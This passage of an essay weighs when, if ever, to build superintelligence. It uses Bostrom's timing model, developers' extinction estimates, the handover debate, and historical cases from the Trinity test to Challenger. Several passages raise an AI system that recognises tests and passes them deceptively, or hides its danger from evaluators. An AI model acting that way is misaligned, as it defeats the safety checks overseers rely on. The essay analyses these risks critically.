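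His simplest calculation covers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence would produce treatments that keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the machine kills everyone is *x*, building it gives people an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

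The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent. The acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. With the original life expectancies and a discount rate of 3 percent, meaning that each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and the 40 years about 18. The highest acceptable risk is then about 44 percent, which is still a very large gamble.

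All these limits assume that people must launch the machine now or never. If they can wait, the question becomes whether the risk would fall enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, giving people an expected 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, years of life. If they wait a year, only 97.5 percent of them will live to see the launch. To make up for those deaths, the chance of success has to rise from 80 to about 82 percent, so waiting is better if a year of safety work brings the risk below about 18 percent.

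If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year's delay only has to lower it to below about 49 percent to be worthwhile. If it starts at 5 percent, the delay has to cut it by almost half, to 2.6 percent. At 1 percent, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely, because more than 1 percent of people would die in the meantime.

Bostrom repeats this kind of comparison over many years to find the best time to launch. His results, without any discounting, include these:

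| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting often achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. When it is very fast, people don't need to wait long. But the results are sensitive to the assumptions. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, the best policy changes from launching now to waiting 29 years if Bostrom applies a 3 percent discount rate.

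He thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they could then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The plan depends on developers being able to pause, which is hard if they are in a race, and on the system being safe to study during the pause.

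The argument also depends on tests. In one version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with an 80 percent chance of causing disaster fails about four tests in five. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing. But a system that recognizes tests would pass far more often, and the better it was at deceiving developers, the sooner those who followed Bostrom's policy would launch it.

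Bostrom recognizes that the best timing differs from person to person. Someone of 85 with a failing heart has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child can wait for decades. A society that gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor has a reason to hurry. He also warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered, and if it exempted national security, the work might move into military programs with less oversight.

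A breakthrough in ordinary medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that aging would soon slow by 90 percent without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. A less powerful AI might produce such a breakthrough.

### The odds that developers give

In June 2025, two of the founders of the news site Axios asked whether anyone would board a plane with a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster, or build one and let others board it. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian report on their column, lists AI company leaders' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Musk, who founded the company behind the chatbot Grok, said 20 percent, and Amodei said 10 to 25 percent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number but called the risk fairly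 high.

The argument intensified in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes Hubinger as saying, "Yes, we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers and later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI.

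These figures are not strictly comparable, because Hubinger's covers ten years and the others, as reported, have no end date. None comes from a calculation that anyone could check. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists have hardly asked where such numbers come from, and have assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The complaint is reasonable. Nobody has ever seen a superintelligent machine, so knowing how to train a model doesn't tell an engineer how likely such a machine is to destroy civilization.

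Still, together with Jones's table, the estimates show what some of the builders think they are doing. If γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent when AI brings only faster growth and 29 percent when it also doubles the length of life. All of the estimates fall between these limits. So a developer who believes the risk is 10 or 20 percent cannot easily defend the project on the grounds of prosperity alone, and needs to believe that AI will also bring something like a cure for aging.

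He also needs to explain why he should not wait for a better plan. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of launching from Hubinger's 10 percent to below about 7.8 percent. Nobody knows whether a year of research would do that. But a field that still lacks a plan may have much left to learn, and Bostrom's case for haste is weakest when people would learn a lot from a little more time.

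### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Without a medical revolution, everyone alive today will die fairly soon, but humanity might last another million years. If so, delaying superintelligence by a century would use up at most 0.01 percent of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by much more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Bostrom notes his own 2003 finding that very long delays could be best when future generations are counted.

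Bostrom does not claim that the interests of existing people settle the matter. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" or the one he would endorse overall. The 97 percent is therefore an answer to a narrow question, and anyone who uses it as advice to governments is taking it further than he does.

The narrow question still matters because selfish people may act on the answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. They will die in a few decades anyway, so they have less to lose than the species does. It also finds that better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since they could tempt such people to launch a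 machine they would otherwise have considered too risky.

Jones found that if AI does not lengthen lives, caring more about the future lowers the risk that people should accept, and in the extreme case no risk is acceptable. But if AI does lengthen lives, every later generation benefits too. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent as people give the future more weight.

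In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, so twice as many people are alive at any time. Someone who simply adds up well-being would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust this method. Even by this method, though, future generations would lose almost nothing if they got their longer lives a little later, at a lower risk.

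### Handing over on purpose

Jones and Bostrom both treat extinction as a disaster, but some people would welcome machines that took humanity's place. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson have defended versions of the view that AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity. Parents do not usually think it is bad that their children will one day run the world, and supporters of this view argue that people could feel similarly about machines that had rich lives and did worthwhile things.

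Comparing the machines to children assumes a lot about them. Children share their parents' nature and mostly absorb their customs, whereas a machine might pursue some goal that was an odd by-product of its training, and nobody can yet tell whether it would experience anything. A future full of machines that felt nothing would hardly be a success for anyone. Even people who are confident about these successors might object to being replaced while still alive.

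A milder version, known as *handover*, keeps people alive and comfortable but deliberately transfers the important decisions to machines. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the idea in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. In its happy form, kind and wise machines run companies and then government institutions, and people become passengers in a very nice car. Ball despises the idea, but he says that some who discuss it think it would be a good future, while others dislike it but consider it inevitable.

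In November 2026, companies began to quarrel publicly over the subject. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that on November 18 Altman said people in Silicon Valley increasingly expected or even advocated giving control to AI. He said he and Brockman agreed that this would be a "terrible idea". The two men differed over the risks and how to prevent it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

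A week after Altman spoke, Axios reported that the idea was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources said some employees associated with Amodei thought people would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this and said Amodei had always supported human oversight.

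Amodei answered the same day in a long post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He, too, called turning over government to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thought the same argument applied word for word to rule by AI. He saw letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug as a different matter and had mixed views on it. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing anything in their products.

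The evidence that Anthropic favors handover is therefore weak. It consists mainly of anonymous sources and an old product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." The executives who criticized the idea also compete with Anthropic for customers and political goodwill. Altman, Wang and Amodei all gave the same answer to the central question.

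Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because Ball's argument applies even if nobody wants a handover. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners, and those of its competitors, have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Ball is adding market competition to Kaczynski's argument. Musk has long predicted that people will end up "like pet Labradors", which is roughly what Butler expected in 1863.

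Ball's own case for human authority does not rely on people remaining cleverer than machines. He argues that a citizen does not lose his rights just because his neighbor has better judgment, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. This is a good reason for people to keep control, but Ball does not yet show how they could do so alongside such machines, which he admits is hard to describe.

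### Who gets to decide

Amodei says that AI should be under democratic government. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process for something so important would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. "No one voted for this," it says, "nor would they if given the chance." It is true that no one voted for the companies' decision to pursue superintelligence, but the claim that people would not vote for it is a prediction, because nobody has held such a vote.

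The essay describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit organization invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. They could suggest how Claude should behave, but Anthropic decided what to do with their suggestions, and nobody asked them whether it should build more powerful models. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about AI companies in general, saying they impose extremely dangerous technology on people without their consent. Amodei did say in a September television interview that some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, though he expected it to take years.

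Bostrom's comparison to surgery fits worst on the question of consent. A heart patient is told the odds and can refuse the operation, even if it would be good for him. Superintelligence would affect everyone, and a company that believes the odds are favorable has no more right to proceed without people's consent than a surgeon does.

The objection cannot require everyone to agree, or one person could block any technology. Governments already allow cars and power stations that kill some people who never agreed to them. But voters can change the laws that allow this, and governments can usually count the deaths and tighten the rules. The decision to accept the risk of superintelligence would have to be made before the first accident, by somebody with the authority to make it for other people.

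Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. If Bostrom is right about the medicine, some of the old and sick would die waiting for treatments that an earlier launch might have given them, and a fair decision would have to take them into account. Voters who came to regret a delay could end it, though too late for those people, whereas no one could undo a launch that killed everyone.

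## Dangerous technologies that were built despite warnings

We can partly test these four answers against other dangerous technologies that people built despite warnings. For each case, it helps to ask what people knew, who knew it, why they went ahead and what happened.

### The fear of setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started enough of these reactions, their heat might start more in the surrounding air, until the whole atmosphere burned.

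Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, described what followed. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Compton took the question more seriously. A participant recalls on Web of Stories that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb scientists a separate laboratory.

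At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski worked through the problem in more detail. He, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602, which they finished in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The report remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

LA-602 compares the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most productive of the likely reactions. They also calculated how much energy the air would lose as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier*,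 a detailed walk through the report, notes that at lower temperatures the air would lose thousands of times as much energy as it gained. At the most dangerous temperature it would still lose 1.6 times as much as it gained, so the reaction would die out.

A factor of 1.6 is small, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 meters in radius to billions of degrees, because in a smaller ball the fast particles would escape with their energy. The first bomb fell short of this by a factor of roughly 100 million.

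Even so, the report concludes that the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work would be highly desirable. In October 1945, Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test that July than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

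At the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb, on July 16, 1945, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior science administrator, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he expected. Bethe worried instead about whether a part he had helped design would work.

People now often tell this story as an example of recklessness. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recently wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere but ran the test anyway, and he feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier* objects that the physicists had already ruled the danger out. That is mostly right. One of the project's own experts raised the warning, and others checked it before the test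 and got the right answer, much as Pinker would expect. But they checked it in secret, so nobody outside a small circle could have caught a mistake.

### Three in a million

The physicists had no agreed limit on acceptable risk. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, as Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

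Kent, a physicist, cannot see how any calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe offered two different explanations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and in 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he apparently never corrected the interview, although it made him appear to have gambled with everyone's lives.

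If so, one man had decided privately what risk the human race should accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals an expected 7,000 deaths or so, not counting everyone who would have been born later. Many people might have accepted that risk in wartime, but no one asked them.

Kent discussed a more recent case, a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Around 2000, physicists assessed whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had good theoretical reasons to think it could not. They also argued that the Moon had survived 4.5 billion years of bombardment by cosmic rays. Under one set of assumptions, this argument showed only that the risk was below about one in 10,000, which the physicists described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent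 criticized it. The collider has since run without causing such a disaster, but Kent objected to how its supporters had judged the risk. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits on risk before an experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it.

### Why the bomb went ahead

The physicist Leo Szilard had tried much earlier to keep the bomb out of German hands. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms, he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish anything that might show a chain reaction was possible.

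Fermi was reluctant to keep quiet because he considered a chain reaction a remote possibility. According to Szilard, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means they might die of it. Fermi eventually agreed to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results in March and April. Within days of the second paper, German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives. One team's decision to publish was enough to defeat the plan for secrecy, as in the unilateralist's curse.

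That summer, Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. Szilard had failed to keep the physics from Germany, so he wanted America to build one first. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned similarly about their rivals.

The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first lost its basis before the Allied bomb was ready. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Allied project out of fear of Hitler, left Los Alamos that December. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the remaining scientists tested the bomb ten weeks later.

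In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their predictions were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could come afterwards. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The government also had reasons to continue. It had spent about $2 billion, it was still at war, and some officials wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. In July 1945, Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused to surrender on publicly stated terms, but President Truman apparently never saw the petition.

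The Manhattan Project scientists had accepted the work as a defense against Germany, but when Germany was defeated, almost all of them found another reason to carry on. Their decision was not stupid, and the war with Japan was a serious reason. But a company that says it is building a dangerous machine only because its rivals otherwise would may find it just as hard to stop if those rivals drop out.

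### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15 megatons.

Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, gives the usual explanation. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers wrongly assumed that only one would react. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the form they were counting on, lithium-6, made up only 40 percent of the lithium, so on this account they had expected more than half of it not to react.

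The story seems to be wrong, though its simplicity has made it popular. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, write that scientists did know very little about lithium-7, the supposedly inert form, and that their estimate of how readily it reacts in the relevant way rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to it, and an independent check at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood. The false explanation had even entered internal Los Alamos documents, and it is harder for the people responsible to learn from a failure if they remember the wrong cause.

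An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have wiped out LA-602's margin of 1.6 against ignition. But LA-602 had deliberately exaggerated the danger, and its conclusion also relied on a much larger margin, because the bomb had far too little energy to start ignition. Bravo's predicted yield of 6 megatons was a best guess. Los Alamos had also calculated an upper limit, because the scientists running the test asked for one. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that the actual yield of 15 megatons was within that limit. The rule was to protect people against the largest possible explosion and equipment against the most likely one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, allowed for an even bigger blast when he decided how far away to keep the aircraft, which may have saved lives.

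That caution did not protect the people downwind, and fallout overexposed about 665 residents of the Marshall Islands to radiation. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. Fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen on a boat outside the official danger area. One of them died that September, though radiation may have been only part of the cause. Officials had drawn up the danger area to keep foreign observers away, and it had little to do with radiation.

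The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed a shift in the wind for the contamination, and Wellerstein also says the wind changed. The task force's own weather officers objected that their forecast had been fairly accurate, and Kunkle and Ristvet agree. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as expected, because the cloud would still have been enormous. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud 45 miles across after ten minutes.

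The choice of site made the fallout worse. The scientists set off Bravo on a reef because they needed solid ground to take detailed measurements. The explosion drew up pulverized coral, which soon fell back as radioactive dust. The scientists knew that a test on a barge in deep water would produce less local fallout, and they used barges for four of the six tests in the series. So the islanders suffered partly from an honest mistake about where the fallout would go and partly from a decision to put detailed measurements ahead of reducing the fallout.

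The Bravo accident didn't stop nuclear testing. When India's prime minister called for a halt, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium within two months of the accident, arguing that the Soviet Union could cheat and catch up. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* notes that public anger eventually contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

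### Leaded gasoline

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. William Mansfield Clark, of the US Public Health Service, warned in 1922 that lead from exhausts could become a serious menace to public health, but the first leaded gasoline went on sale the next year. In October 1924, the compound killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery and made dozens more ill.

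The government held a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925, and the producers suspended sales. An executive of the company that sold the lead additive called it an apparent gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. A committee of experts then studied garage workers and drivers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use over a longer time might give a different result, and recommended that the government continue the research. The government left most of this research to the industry for the next forty years.

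Henderson was right. Lead from exhausts damaged children's brains and contributed to heart disease around the world. Rich countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the worldwide phase-out would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

Unlike an elevator maker, whose customers would notice a fall, the companies sold a product that worked very well for the driver who bought it and spread the harm thinly over everybody else. The experts who cleared it were not fools either, but they looked for harm that would show up within months. After that, critics had to prove an injury that was nearly impossible to detect in any one person.

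### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began greatly expanding its own germ weapons program, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people.

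Soviet leaders knew that their biological weapons were dangerous and illegal. The United States had given up its own program in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that this was a trick, and the treaty banning biological weapons included no inspections that could have shown otherwise. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were doing the same. Prominent scientists had also lobbied for the Soviet program, which brought money to a branch of biology that Soviet politics had held back for decades.

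In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet bioweapons program, later said that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. The program continued after the accident. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

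This case supports Vinge's prediction about secret competition better than anything he cited. But the race was partly imaginary, since the rival had stopped. Grace's point that people can race because they are mistaken about their situation applies here, though an argument alone would not have changed the Soviet leaders' minds, because they would have needed a way to check that the rival had stopped.

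### Making flu viruses more transmissible

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another.

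The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic strain naturally, and they hoped the results would help health officials recognize dangerous changes and prepare vaccines. Their critics feared an accident or a deliberate release, and doubted that the benefits required taking such a risk. A US advisory board at first recommended leaving key details out of the published papers. It reversed its advice in March 2012, after the researchers revised them, and both papers appeared that year. The researchers had paused this kind of work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

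In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories doing it for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Fouchier answered that the safeguards in his laboratory made the true risk many orders of magnitude smaller. They disagreed largely about how far to trust precautions that people have to carry out every day.

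Laboratory safety failures in 2014 helped critics of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) describes how staff at a US government campus found old vials of smallpox in a cardboard box labeled "1954". Workers at the Centers for Disease Control mishandled live anthrax and sent another laboratory a harmless flu virus accidentally mixed with H5N1. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a new review system, and ordered another pause in May 2025.

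Nobody has traced an outbreak to the ferret experiments. That is consistent with Fouchier's estimate, but it would probably also be true if Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, because even their higher figure implies only one pandemic in about a thousand laboratory-years. Laboratories have not yet done this work for nearly long enough to show which estimate is correct.

### How competent organizations fail

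The missing filter at Sverdlovsk was a simple mistake, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents from time to time however well people run them. He thought this was because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and because they are "tightly coupled", which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

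His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to indicate too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see. They were much like Wiener's patient, who has sound muscles but no sense of where his limbs are.

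Testing cannot easily rule out accidents in which several parts fail together. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations will never occur, but any of them could. Extra safety devices can help, but they also add parts that can fail. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, put tighter limits on genetic engineering, and accept systems such as air travel, where people can learn from many smaller accidents.

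Other researchers replied that some organizations, such as air traffic control centers and aircraft carrier crews, run complicated systems for years with remarkably few accidents. They train constantly, encourage people to report mistakes, and let junior staff stop an operation. Their record shows that accidents don't have to be frequent, but Perrow claimed only that they are inevitable eventually, which a few decades of safe operation can't refute. This makes his theory hard to test, and he gave no exact measure of complexity or coupling. It is most useful as a warning about systems in which even one accident would be too many.

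The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different kind of failure, in which people had known about the fault for years. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found damage to a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but they found a plausible cause and calculated that the seal would still hold. When damage appeared again, it no longer surprised them. Over several years they accepted more and more of it, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment.

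In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had changed in steps too small for anyone to object to. She called this the "normalization of deviance". She had expected to find that managers broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against launching because the weather would be much colder than on any previous flight. They showed that the worst leak past the boosters' rubber seals had happened on the coldest launch so far, but seals had also leaked in warm weather, so the link to cold looked weak. They had left out most of the flights without damage. With those included, all four flights below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones.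 NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument.

The commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster put more weight on pressure to keep to the schedule. The two accounts are compatible, because a tight schedule gives people a reason to accept the next small departure from the standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers had taken the program's 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last mission as proof of safety, but if the engineers were right, there was still a 79 percent chance that all 24 would come back safely. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

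Something similar may have happened with the Pacific bomb tests. Wellerstein points out that before Bravo, scientists generally did not map the fallout downwind of the tests there. In 1952, a 10.4-megaton explosion sent most of its fallout north over the open sea, but scientists recorded only the small amount that went south. Unlike the shuttle engineers, they lacked evidence of damage because they had not collected it.

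### "Technically sweet"

Perrow and Vaughan explain how people can fail to see a danger, but scientists also have a motive not to look hard for one. In 1949, Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Two years later, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He explained why in April 1954, a few weeks after Bravo, at a government hearing about his loyalty. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said this had also happened with the atomic bomb.

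This fits what Rotblat heard from his colleagues in 1944, and Joy later admitted to something similar about engineers in general. The attraction mainly affects which questions scientists put off, and does not make them indifferent to danger. Oppenheimer took the ignition problem straight to Compton, and Teller, who had raised it, was also the hydrogen bomb's most persistent champion. Scientists had to settle whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere before they tested it, but they could wait until afterwards to consider what the world would be like with such bombs in it.

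Technical curiosity is not a full explanation either. At the hearing, Oppenheimer was defending himself against people who suspected he had opposed the bomb out of disloyalty, so he had some reason to stress the technical side. The work also required factories, and in each of these cases a government or a company wanted the result and was willing to pay for it.

### How far these cases can be trusted

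People remember disasters, so a list like this one makes warnings look more reliable than they are. In the 1970s, the biochemists Erwin Chargaff and Liebe Cavalieri warned that moving genes between species could have terrible consequences. Biologists have since done countless such experiments under safety rules, and *Nautilus* reported in 2015 that none had had hazardous repercussions. Teller's question about the air also turned out to be groundless. The list also includes only technologies that people went ahead with, so it can't show how often they hold back, as the United States did with germ weapons.

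Another bias works in the opposite direction. Humanity survived every one of these cases, but nobody would be writing the history if it had not. Suppose the physicists had been wrong about some constant of nature, and the first nuclear test had carried a one-in-three chance of burning the atmosphere. Everyone alive afterwards would still remember a test that went well. A long record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, at least for dangers that would leave no survivors. Ordinary accidents, such as the loss of a space shuttle, don't have this problem because people are left to count them.

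Unlike AI, none of these technologies pursued a goal. LA-602 could rule out a disaster because nitrogen follows the same laws whether or not anyone is testing it, and lead was just as toxic when the committee was studying it. A flu virus is more like AI because it multiplies and can evolve around people's defenses, but it does so without a plan. When a danger was concealed, as at Sverdlovsk, the people in charge concealed it, whereas an AI system that recognized when it was being tested could conceal a danger itself.

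## Dangerous technologies that people held back

Some technologists think nobody can refuse a useful invention for long. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a post titled "The future of AI is already written". Drago answers in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. History offers some evidence for this, because scientists and governments have sometimes practiced *restraint*, which means deciding not to build or use a feasible technology that offers some gain.

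### The recombinant DNA pause

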